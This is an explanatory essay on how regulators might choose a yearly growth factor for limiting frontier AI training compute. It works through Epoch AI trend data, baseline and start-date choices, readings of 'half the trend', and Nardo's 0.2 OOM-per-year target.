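# How to choose a yearly growth limit for frontier AI training compute

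## What a yearly growth limit on training compute sets

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A yearly growth limit allows the largest training run to grow only by a set factor each year. If the factor is 2, the largest permitted run doubles every year. Advocates want to slow AI development without halting it, and the limit's effect depends mostly on the factor. After five years, the largest permitted run is about 4.5 times its original size with a factor of 1.35, and more than 3,000 times with a factor of 5.

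Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023 that the most advanced AI projects might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". No known law sets a yearly limit on this growth.

### Training compute and its unit

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the size of the run. Large runs now exceed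 10^26 FLOP, which researchers usually write as 1e26. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM, so 1e27 is one OOM above 1e26. The frontier run is the largest run carried out up to a given date.

A developer trains a large model in stages. In pre-training, which was the longest stage until recently, the model adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) on a very large and varied body of data. Post-training then continues the process through fine-tuning on narrower data or through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own output.

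### Why compute serves as a lever

Models improve fairly steadily with training compute. Under regular relationships called scaling laws, a model's error falls as compute rises, if data and parameters increase to match. Ability at particular tasks improves less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites early versions of GPT-3, which scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2e22 FLOP and then improved sharply. A limit on compute growth therefore spaces out increases in scale, but new abilities may still arrive in jumps.

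Compute is also easier to count and control than the other inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which are far easier to copy and far harder to withhold. A developer has to decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before a training run begins, so it can estimate the total compute in advance. Heim and Koessler add that outside parties, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, can check this estimate without learning the developer's trade secrets. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note that advanced training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run inconspicuously, and that a handful of companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the manufacture of fabrication machines.

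Compute is only loosely linked to danger, however. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but was trained with less than 1e23 FLOP, two orders of magnitude below GPT-4. Algorithms also improve, so reaching the same performance takes less compute each year. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

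For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Tests of each model's capabilities would then determine most of the safeguards. They accept precautionary measures tied to compute, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary. A growth limit relies more heavily on compute, because the FLOP count alone determines whether a run may go ahead.

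### A fixed ceiling and a rising one

Several governments have written compute figures into rules, always as fixed numbers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models above 1e26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Both figures trigger duties, and a developer that fulfills those duties may train as large a model as it likes.

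A growth limit is a ceiling on the size of training runs that rises on a schedule. A fixed ceiling would forbid any run above a certain size permanently, or until someone changed the number. The difference matters because the field moves past any fixed number quickly. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, projects how many notable models will pass 1e26 FLOP. Its median projection is about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. The paper concludes that regulators would have to handle a great many models or raise the threshold over time.

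A rising ceiling also leaves a smaller hardware overhang than a fixed one. The overhang is compute that exists but that a limit keeps out of training runs, and it makes a sudden jump possible if the limit fails. If developers could increase their runs 5x a year and the limit permits 2x, the largest feasible run after three years is about 16 times the largest permitted one. Under a fixed ceiling, it would be 125 times the largest permitted one.

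### The formula

The whole rule fits in one line:

permitted size in year t = baseline × g^t

The baseline is the run size the limit starts from, g is the yearly growth factor, and t is the number of years since the start date. Fractions of a year count, so with g = 2, the limit after six months is 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times the baseline.

People state growth in several units and often get confused converting between them. For a yearly growth factor g, the percentage is (g − 1) × 100, so growth of 200% a year means tripling. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g. The number of orders of magnitude (OOM) a year is the base-10 logarithm of g. Growth factors multiply from year to year and OOMs add, so 0.2 OOM a year for five years makes one OOM, a tenfold increase. The last column of the table applies each factor for five years to a baseline of 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025.

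| Growth factor | Growth a year | Doubling time | OOM a year | Permitted run in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35x | 35% | 28 months | 0.13 | 2.2e27 FLOP |
| 1.58x | 58% | 18 months | 0.20 | 5e27 FLOP |
| 2x | 100% | 12 months | 0.30 | 1.6e28 FLOP |
| 3x | 200% | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 1.2e29 FLOP |
| 4x | 300% | 6 months | 0.60 | 5.1e29 FLOP |
| 5x | 400% | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 1.6e30 FLOP |

### What a rule must fix besides the factor

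Two rules with the same yearly growth limit g can permit very different training runs, because each rule also needs a baseline size, a start date and a definition of what counts toward the limit.

If regulators set the baseline three times too high, every later limit will also be three times too high. With a growth limit of 2x a year, this error gives developers a head start of 19 months. At 5x a year the head start is only 8 months, so the baseline matters more when the growth limit is stricter. Errors of this size are realistic. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels estimates "confident" if they are accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. At 2x a year, a factor of 30 equals almost five years of permitted growth.

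The start date determines whether growth before the rule applies counts against the limit. Suppose legislators adopt a 2x limit in mid-2027 and count from 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025. The limit then starts at 2e27 FLOP. If developers have meanwhile kept growing their runs 5x a year, the frontier run is already 1.25e28 FLOP, and nobody may train another model of that size until early 2030. The legislators could avoid this by using the frontier run of mid-2027 as the baseline, but then they accept all the growth up to that date, and any developer that expects the rule has a reason to finish a very large run first.

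The most contested of these choices is which compute to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* finds no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU adds together the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by AI models).

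Heim and Koessler argue for counting only pre-training compute. They say that the scaling laws describe pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to it, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would make repeated measurement impractical. Their position is reasonable for a filter but riskier for a growth limit, because a developer that has reached the limit on pre-training could use its spare chips for post-training. Heim and Koessler report that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

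Their figures also date from 2024, and the balance between the stages has since become less settled. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's newer model had the smaller final run. Epoch expected the company to return to larger totals once it had learned to scale post-training productively. Judged by final runs alone, OpenAI would have seemed to be slowing down, even though its projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

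Regulators would also have to decide where one training run ends and the next begins. In its projections, Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under a growth limit, such additional training could either count toward the original model's allowance or receive a new one. If it receives a new one, a developer can keep training the same model through several permitted runs.

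### The baseline for the worked examples

Every worked example starts from 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. As of September 2026, this was still the largest training run Epoch listed. Epoch based the estimate on what it knew of the resources behind the earlier Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. It arrived at 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch considers the result significantly uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague.

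No newer estimate has replaced it. The ten most recent items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which run to 3 December 2026, include no training-compute figure for any 2026 model. Developers publish very little about training compute. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. That can't be converted to FLOP without the type of chip and the length of the run. If 100,000 H100s ran for ninety days at the average rate that Epoch's figures imply for Grok 4, they would perform about 4e26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's total. Faster chips or a longer run could yield several times more. If the frontier had kept growing 5x a year from mid-2025, a run in September 2026 would use about 3e27 FLOP.

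Anthropic, another leading developer, discloses no more. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI can sometimes infer compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch's own checks on models of known size. But Epoch does not apply it to reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through each question, and both Claude models reason this way by default.

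So 5e26 is probably too low an estimate of the frontier in late 2026, by an unknown amount. This doesn't affect a comparison of growth factors, because the baseline multiplies every result equally. A real rule would need a more accurate baseline, which regulators could get only from the developers or the companies that run the data centres.

### Six places to find a factor

Nothing in the formula favours one value of g over another. Anyone who proposes a factor has to take it from somewhere else, and that outside quantity is the anchor. There are six main candidates:

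- A fraction of the past trend would permit some set share of the growth in frontier runs, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 5x a year since 2020.
- A target from 2023 fixes growth directly at 0.2 OOM, or 1.58x, a year.
- Hardware price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, would let runs grow only as fast as a constant budget buys more compute.
- A growth cap on the whole stock of AI chips, which analysts count in H100-equivalents by converting each chip to the performance of one Nvidia H100, would restrict training runs by way of the hardware available to them.
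- The pace of safety research would tie growth to safety throughput, meaning how much safety research and testing people can complete in a year.
- A target date starts from a scale of training that no developer should reach before a chosen year, and the formula, solved for g, then gives the factor.

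## A fraction of the historical four-to-five-fold trend

The simplest source for a growth factor is past growth, which Epoch AI estimates at 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. People who want to base a limit on that rate could disagree about which models and years to measure, and about what a fraction of a growth rate means.

### How Epoch measures the trend

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,500 AI models. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises as training runs grow. Epoch's more recent estimates cover only language models and count only the five largest as frontier.

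When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI uses that number. Otherwise, it prefers to count the training operations, according to its *Estimation*. For most language models, the total is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data × the number of passes over that data.

If the developer hasn't published those details, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of peak speed that real runs achieve, typically 30–50%. For example, OpenAI reported that its largest ImageGPT model took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At 1.25e14 operations a second per chip and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP. If the hardware is also unknown, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. In one check, this method gave 4.6e24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, which really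 used 1.0e24.

The estimates are weakest at the frontier, where the trend matters most. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of its least certain class of estimates, because the figure relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the training duration. Epoch's list of large models gives 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. In a later newsletter, Epoch said it expected the model to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which would suggest a training run several times as large as the listed figure.

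With an estimate for each model, Epoch fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against the release date:

log10(compute) = a + b × date

The slope b is the growth in OOMs a year, so a slope of 0.7 means compute grows 5x a year. To get an interval, Epoch randomly draws a new sample from its list of models, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits the line again. It repeats this at least hundreds of times. The 90% interval covers the middle 90% of the slopes.

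That interval reflects how much the result depends on which models are in the sample. It doesn't account for errors that all the recent estimates share. Suppose Epoch's estimates were right in 2020 but gradually fell to a third of the true values by 2025. True growth of 5x a year would then appear as 4x. Such drift is plausible because frontier developers have published fewer training details in recent years.

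### The estimates from 2022 to 2026

In a 2022 paper, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models, meaning those that were influential, widely used or state of the art, grew 4.4x a year from 2010 to 2022. In 2024, Epoch repeated the analysis on data up to May of that year, with more than three times as many compute estimates, and recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary. The separate results, shown here with two later ones, vary more widely than that range.

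| Models | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Frontier models, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x–4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
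| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |
| Five largest language models | since 2020 (2025 estimate) | 4.8x | 4.1x–5.6x |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 (2026 estimate) | 5x | 4x–6x |

The gap between 4.2x and 3.3x comes from two models that play the board game Go, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch left them out as untypical because they used most of their compute to simulate games. The definition of "frontier" matters as much. Epoch's 2022 definition, which selected models well above the average size of their time, would have given 3.7x a year since 2010 on the 2024 data, against 5.3x for the ten largest. The figure for language models is higher, at 9.5x, because they were small in 2017 and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. Their growth then slowed to about 5x a year.

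Epoch also checked whether growth of 4–5x a year could reproduce the training compute of known models. Starting from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4x a year gives 1e25 by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 5x gives 3e25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2e25. For Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the two rates give 4e25 and 8e25, and the estimate is 5e25. The fit is good, but it is a weak test of forecasting, because someone who had only the data from before GPT-3 would have chosen a rate anywhere from 3x to 7x.

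Later estimates focus on language models. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated growth of 4.8x a year from 42 models. Epoch AI gave a figure of roughly 5x in its 2026 summary and kept it in its November 2026 update, which puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold.

The newest figure contains little information about 2026, because Grok 4, from mid-2025, is still the largest training run with a published compute estimate. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest run grew by a little over 4x a year. If no larger run had followed by September 2026, the average since GPT-3 would have dropped to a little over 3x a year. Any larger runs since Grok 4 can't be added to the trend line without FLOP figures.

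Tech Jacks Solutions' *The 44x Problem* gives a far higher figure, crediting Epoch with a finding that frontier training compute grew about 44 times a year between 2023 and 2026. The trade site marks the data as having no working URL. In another article, the site says compute grew "44 times faster" than before 2023, which is a different claim. Epoch's own page on the long-run trend gives 4.4x a year since 2010, so 44x is probably 4.4x with the decimal point dropped. The figure is also implausibly high, since three years of 44x growth from GPT-4 would produce a 1.8e30 FLOP training run in 2026, more than 3,000 times the size of Grok 4's.

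### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

For the years since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth of frontier runs into three parts:

- The number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year.
- The speed of each chip grew 1.41x a year.
- The length of a run grew 1.53x a year.

The growth factors for more chips, longer runs and faster chips multiply to 3.6x. This is somewhat less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, because Epoch lacks some details for some of the models. Using logarithms, Epoch attributes about 40% of the growth to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. Among the five largest models, the share for more chips rises to 48%.

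Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate of how fast training runs are getting longer. It now finds that training time for the five largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. Epoch still attributes about a third of the scaling to longer runs, but that share fits its older estimate of 1.53x. With overall growth of 4.8x a year, a 1.4x increase in length accounts for closer to a fifth.

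Faster chips are the only part of the trend that would continue without extra effort or money from AI developers, because chipmakers would keep improving their products. The price-performance anchor is based on this improvement.

Growth in run length is the part of the trend most certain to stop. A developer that commits its chips to a long run gives up the chance to start later with better hardware and algorithms. Epoch calculates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money for this reason, and that frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If developers ignored this and let runs grow to a full year, they would reach that length around 2029.

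Epoch's 2025 analysis also estimates that, with the length of runs fixed, growth in training compute falls from 4.8x to 3.2x a year. The 3.2x estimate is based on only 19 models and has an interval of 2.3x to 4.3x. The same analysis estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs grows about 2.4x a year, nearly the same as the 2.3x growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips.

Using more chips depends on money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, and Epoch AI's 2026 figure for growth in training costs is 3.5x a year. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that sustaining compute growth of 4.6x a year until 2030 would take a single cluster costing $200 billion. In its pessimistic scenario, investors lose interest and the largest cluster costs $30 billion.

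Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Developers can also take a larger share of the chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably less than half. Their training runs can therefore grow faster than the total stock of chips for some years, but not indefinitely.

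This matters for the anchor because a limit slows development only if growth would otherwise have been faster. If runs stop getting longer and no developer can increase its share of the world's chips, the largest runs would grow by about 2.4x a year without any rule. Half of a 5x trend is 2.24x on the strictest reading, so a limit set there would change very little.

### What GPT-5 does to the line

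Each earlier version of GPT was about 100 times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 hardly moves Epoch's trend line, because the line follows the largest runs at each date. A smaller run either misses the top five or adds one point to several dozen. But GPT-5 does call into question whether the largest runs still produce the best models. According to Epoch's newsletter, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At 5x a year, record training compute would have grown 56-fold over that period.

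Epoch thinks the gap is temporary, because developers were scaling post-training from a base of only about 1% of the total. By one estimate, they were increasing it 10x every four months. Epoch expected this could not last much more than a year before post-training took up a large part of the budget. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest run so far, fits that expectation, though Epoch added that the return to the old trend might not last long either.

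### Three meanings of "half the trend"

Suppose negotiators accept 5x a year as the historical trend and agree to allow half of it. They could still mean three different limits. One party might halve the factor, which gives 2.5x. Another might halve the increase, from 400% to 200% a year, which gives 3x. A third might halve the growth on a logarithmic scale, from 0.70 to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, which gives 2.24x, the square root of 5.

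The table gives the general formula for allowing a share s of a trend G. The last two columns assume the 5x trend, and the last column also assumes a starting point of 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025.

| What the parties halve | Formula | Limit if the trend is 5x | Limit if the trend is 4x | Years to reach 100 times the baseline | Permitted run in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full trend) | G | 5x | 4x | 2.9 | 1.6e30 FLOP |
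| The factor | s × G | 2.5x | 2x | 5.0 | 4.9e28 FLOP |
| The increase | 1 + s × (G − 1) | 3x | 2.5x | 4.2 | 1.2e29 FLOP |
| The logarithm | G^s | 2.24x | 2x | 5.7 | 2.8e28 FLOP |

If negotiators agreed on "half" the historical trend without specifying a formula, then after five years the most generous reading would allow a training run more than four times as large as the strictest reading would.

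The logarithmic reading of "half the trend" is the consistent one because it always doubles the time needed to reach a given scale. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, reaching M times the baseline takes log M / log g years, so halving log g doubles that time for any M and g. With a 5x trend, a run 100 times the baseline arrives after 5.7 years instead of 2.9, and a run 1,000 times the baseline after 8.6 years instead of 4.3. Halving the factor instead, to 2.5x, makes everything take 1.8 times as long, and halving the increase, to 3x, makes it take 1.5 times as long. With a 4x trend, halving the factor does double the time, but only because half of 4 is also its square root.

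The results of the other two readings also depend on the period used to state the trend. Growth of 5x a year is 25x every two years, and half of 25 is 12.5, or 3.5x a year. The same trend is 1.14x a month, and half of that is 0.57x, so developers would have to shrink their largest run by 43% every month. The results vary less when the increase is halved, but they still range from 3.6x a year using the two-year figure to 2.3x using the monthly one. The logarithmic reading gives 2.24x a year whichever period is used.

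By the same calculation, a third of a 5x trend is 1.71x a year and two thirds is 2.92x. A quarter is 1.50x, close to the recent yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar. The 2023 target of 0.2 OOM a year is about 29% of the 5x trend.

### Whether the past pace is a sound reference

Using this anchor assumes that the past pace is a meaningful reference and that some fraction of it is safe. The first assumption holds up reasonably well if the parties agree on whose data to use. Epoch's 2026 interval of 4x to 6x becomes 2x to 2.45x when halved on the logarithmic scale, and after five years the limits at the two ends differ by a factor of less than three. If the parties can choose any sample from the 2024 study, the trend ranges from 3.3x to 9.5x and its half from 1.8x to 3.1x. After five years those limits differ by a factor of 14. A government that wanted a loose rule could cite the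 study's estimate for all notable language models.

The second assumption has much less support, because Epoch's regression doesn't measure harm. The past growth rate depended on how much investors would pay, how quickly chips improved and how long developers were willing to wait for a run to finish. If investors had been willing to pay more, the trend would have been steeper and a limit set at half of it would have been higher, even though a model of a given size would have been just as dangerous.

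Limiting growth to a fraction of the trend can give researchers and regulators more time to study models of one size before the next size arrives. At half the trend, they have twice as long. Whether that is enough depends on how long the work takes, which can't be learned from compute data.

The extra time may also be shorter than it looks. If a limit of 2.24x a year had applied from GPT-4's release, the largest training run permitted two and a half years later would have used 7.5 times GPT-4's compute. Most of the best models of that period used less than three times as much as GPT-4. The limit would have stopped xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, but it would have allowed most of the models that set the state of the art.

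Developers also have an incentive to raise the reference trend before the rule takes effect. If the trend is fitted by regression, a single developer gains little from one oversized run. If Epoch's 42 models were spread evenly over five years, adding a run ten times above the line at the end would raise the fitted trend from 5x to about 5.3x, and half the trend, on a log scale, from 2.24x to 2.30x. The developer gains far more if the same run also becomes its baseline, because a tenfold increase there equals almost three years of permitted growth. More subtly, developers know the true size of their runs and could publish only the figures that push the estimate up.

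Regulators can remove most of this incentive by fixing the reference period in advance, for example 2020 to 2025. They would need a fixed period anyway. If they recalculated the trend every few years and again allowed half, the restrained growth would become the new trend, and the limit would fall from 2.24x to 1.50x and then to 1.22x without anyone deciding to tighten it.

### The case for using it

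Negotiators have less to agree on with this anchor than with the alternatives. They need one growth rate, but they don't have to agree on which scale of training is dangerous or how fast safety research moves. Epoch, a nonprofit that doesn't train frontier models, already publishes that rate, along with the data and code behind most of its analyses. Its central estimates have stayed close to 4x or 5x a year since 2022, even as its dataset grew a lot.

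A single fraction would also require roughly the same slowdown from each of the main developers. Epoch's 2024 study found that training compute for the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had grown by about 5x a year. Meta's had grown by about 7x, with a wide uncertainty interval, so Meta would have had to slow down somewhat more than the others.

Negotiators can also bargain over a fraction more easily than over a technical forecast. A side that wants one third and a side that wants two thirds can meet at a half, and each can explain to its own public what it gave up. The choice of fraction still matters a lot, because with a 5x yearly trend, the largest run permitted after five years is about 15 times the baseline at one third and about 210 times at two thirds.

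## The 2023 target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

Negotiators who can't agree on a fraction of the trend could adopt a ready-made number. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety, proposes that humanity keep growth in the size of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 1.58x, a year from 2020 to 2050. The post credits the figure to Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI.

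### The rule

Nardo's ceiling for year Y is:

log10(largest permitted run in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

The formula gives a ceiling of 1e24 FLOP at the start of 2022, which Nardo took from Epoch's plot as the approximate size of the largest training runs at that time. The ceiling then rises tenfold every five years, to 1e25 in 2027, 1e26 in 2032 and 1e27 in 2037, and reaches about 4e29 by 2050. Applied to 2020, the formula gives a ceiling of 4e23, above the 3e23 used to train GPT-3.

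The starting value of 1e24 FLOP is only a rough reading. In *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, an early 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Sevilla also put the biggest systems at around 1e24 FLOP. His estimate isn't an independent check, because his organisation, Epoch, made the plot that Nardo used. If the largest runs of early 2022 used 3e24 FLOP, a ceiling based on them would reach any given level about 2.4 years sooner.

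Nardo deliberately left open how to measure growth, but suggested a measure called the "effective training footprint", which also counts gains from better algorithms. The dates in this section are for the lenient version of the target, which counts only the FLOP that developers actually use.

### Where 0.2 comes from

Nardo doesn't report why Sevilla suggested 0.2 OOM. The post compares the number with three other growth rates, and the first is probably the closest to an explanation. Nardo writes that machine learning systems grew by 0.2 OOM a year before AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 drew money into the field. In the podcast interview, Sevilla said that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, which is 1.52x or 0.18 OOM a year. He explained that researchers in that period were not spending more on each system, so their runs grew only because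 computers improved.

A limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would bring back roughly the pace of the years before the boom. That pace was slow because few people saw a reason to spend more, not because anyone chose it for safety.

The second comparison is with the 2023 trend, which Nardo put at 0.5 OOM a year. At that rate, runs would grow 100,000-fold in ten years, while under the target the same growth would take 25 years. The target was 40% of the trend on a logarithmic scale, but that share depends on the estimate of the trend, which Epoch AI later put at 5x a year. Keeping the 40% share would then mean a limit of 1.9x a year, which after ten years would allow runs about six times as large as a limit of 0.2 OOM a year.

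For the third comparison, Nardo notes that a limit growing by 0.2 OOM a year doubles every 18 months, slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Nardo comes closer to justifying the target with a claim about the economy. Society needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, Nardo argues, so growth above the target would bring little benefit. Meanwhile, people could enjoy an "AI summer harvest" as the effects of existing models spread. Nardo gives no data for the five-to-ten-year range. Even if it is right, it supports waiting that long after a large shock, and it doesn't show that growth of 0.2 OOM a year is slow enough to avoid the next one. At that rate, the compute used in training runs grows 10-fold in five years and 100-fold in ten.

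Sevilla has wavered on whether AI development should slow down. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), he said that on some days he thought society would benefit from going slowly and on others that AI should go a bit faster. He also saw a case for moving quickly to the point where AI systems could help researchers make AI safe. He called compute a natural lever for governments because they can measure it and exclude people from it.

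### The analogy with the 2°C target

Nardo explicitly declines to justify the number or propose a policy for achieving it. The target is meant to unite people who support different policies for different reasons. It is modelled on the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, in which governments agreed to hold global warming to well below 2°C. Nardo credits the 2°C target with giving governments and organisations a clear, measurable goal and a shared idea of success. It was a first step towards coordination, and countries could accept it without agreeing on how to cut emissions.

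The analogy gives a sensible account of what a target can do before any law exists, since a person who worries about job losses and a person who worries about losing control of AI could both support 0.2 OOM a year. However, the passage of the Paris Agreement that Nardo quotes also includes a reason for its limits, which is that holding warming to these levels would "significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change". Nardo's one-sentence target includes no reason, so its supporters would have little to say to a government that asked for 0.3 OOM instead, which after ten years would allow training runs ten times as large as 0.2 OOM would.

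The 2°C target limits total warming, whereas Nardo's target limits yearly growth and allows training compute to rise 400,000-fold between 2022 and 2050. A fixed ceiling on training compute would be closer to the climate target. Governments also adopted the 2°C target before the world had warmed by that much, but GPT-4 had already passed Nardo's ceiling when the post appeared, about two weeks after the model's release.

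Nardo first gave the target's doubling time as 8 months, then changed it to 18 after a reader's correction, calling the mistake a typo. Another reader suggested a less technical target, such as 50% a year, because the audience includes non-specialists. That target would be stricter, allowing a 58-fold increase over ten years, compared with 100-fold under Nardo's.

### Why the baseline lies in the past

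Nardo fixed the baseline at 1 January 2022, 15 months before publishing the post. If the baseline were instead the size of the largest run on the day of the negotiations, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying the talks, because the largest runs would keep growing in the meantime.

The gain from delay is large. Suppose the frontier grows 5x a year and the agreed limit is 1.58x. If the parties wait a year and then start from the new frontier, every later ceiling is 3.2 times as high as it would have been, which equals two and a half years of permitted growth. With Nardo's lower estimate of the trend, each year of delay still doubles every later ceiling. Setting the baseline at a past date removes this gain, along with the reason to rush out a very large run before the rule takes effect.

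The target still leaves room to argue over which past date to use. Nardo acknowledges that an earlier date would make the target stricter and a later one would make it looser. If the parties had chosen March 2023 and used Nardo's estimate of 2.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4, every ceiling would be 16 times as high. Nardo declares 1 January 2022 a "Schelling date", meaning a date that people would converge on without bargaining, but nothing about that day makes it stand out. It could become the obvious choice only if enough people repeated the claim.

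### What the target would have allowed

Solving the formula for the year gives the date at which the ceiling reaches a run of any size:

Y = 2022 + (log10(run size) − 24) / 0.2

Nardo's estimate of 2.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4 gives a release date of 29 March 2029, six years after the real one. Epoch's estimate of 2e25 FLOP gives mid-2028.

The table applies the formula to other runs. The estimate for Grok 3 comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on compute growth. The post also calculates that a data centre in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 to pre-train a model with about 4e27 FLOP.

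| Run | Estimated size | Date of the run or release | Permitted under the target from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3e23 FLOP | May 2020 | already permitted |
| GPT-4 | 2e25 to 2.8e25 FLOP | March 2023 | mid-2028 to March 2029 |
| Gemini Ultra | 5e25 FLOP | December 2023 | mid-2030 |
| Grok 3 | 3e26 FLOP | 2024 | spring 2034 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 FLOP | mid-2025 | mid-2035 |
| A run at the Abilene site | 4e27 FLOP | possible in 2026 | 2040 |

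In mid-2025, the target permitted training runs of about 5e24 FLOP. Grok 4 used a hundred times that, or two orders of magnitude more, so at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year the target would take ten years to permit a run of that size. When Nardo published the post, the equivalent wait for GPT-4 was six years. As long as frontier training compute grows 5x a year, the wait for the largest run grows by two and a half years every year.

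The gap is this large because of the baseline. The same growth factor applied to Grok 4's training compute from mid-2025 would permit 5e27 FLOP by mid-2030, a hundred times Nardo's ceiling for that date.

The target would also forbid many of the training runs that governments now regulate, because Nardo's ceiling doesn't reach the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP until January 2027.

### Objections from readers

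In the comments under *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, one reader argued that the ceiling had to start at the level the field had already reached. Otherwise, every country or company without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029, and few would sign. Nardo replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though the agreement let several countries keep the weapons they already had.

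The reader answered that those countries had the power to threaten others with embargo, invasion or annihilation, and that GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. Several countries that stayed outside the non-proliferation treaty had also built nuclear weapons.

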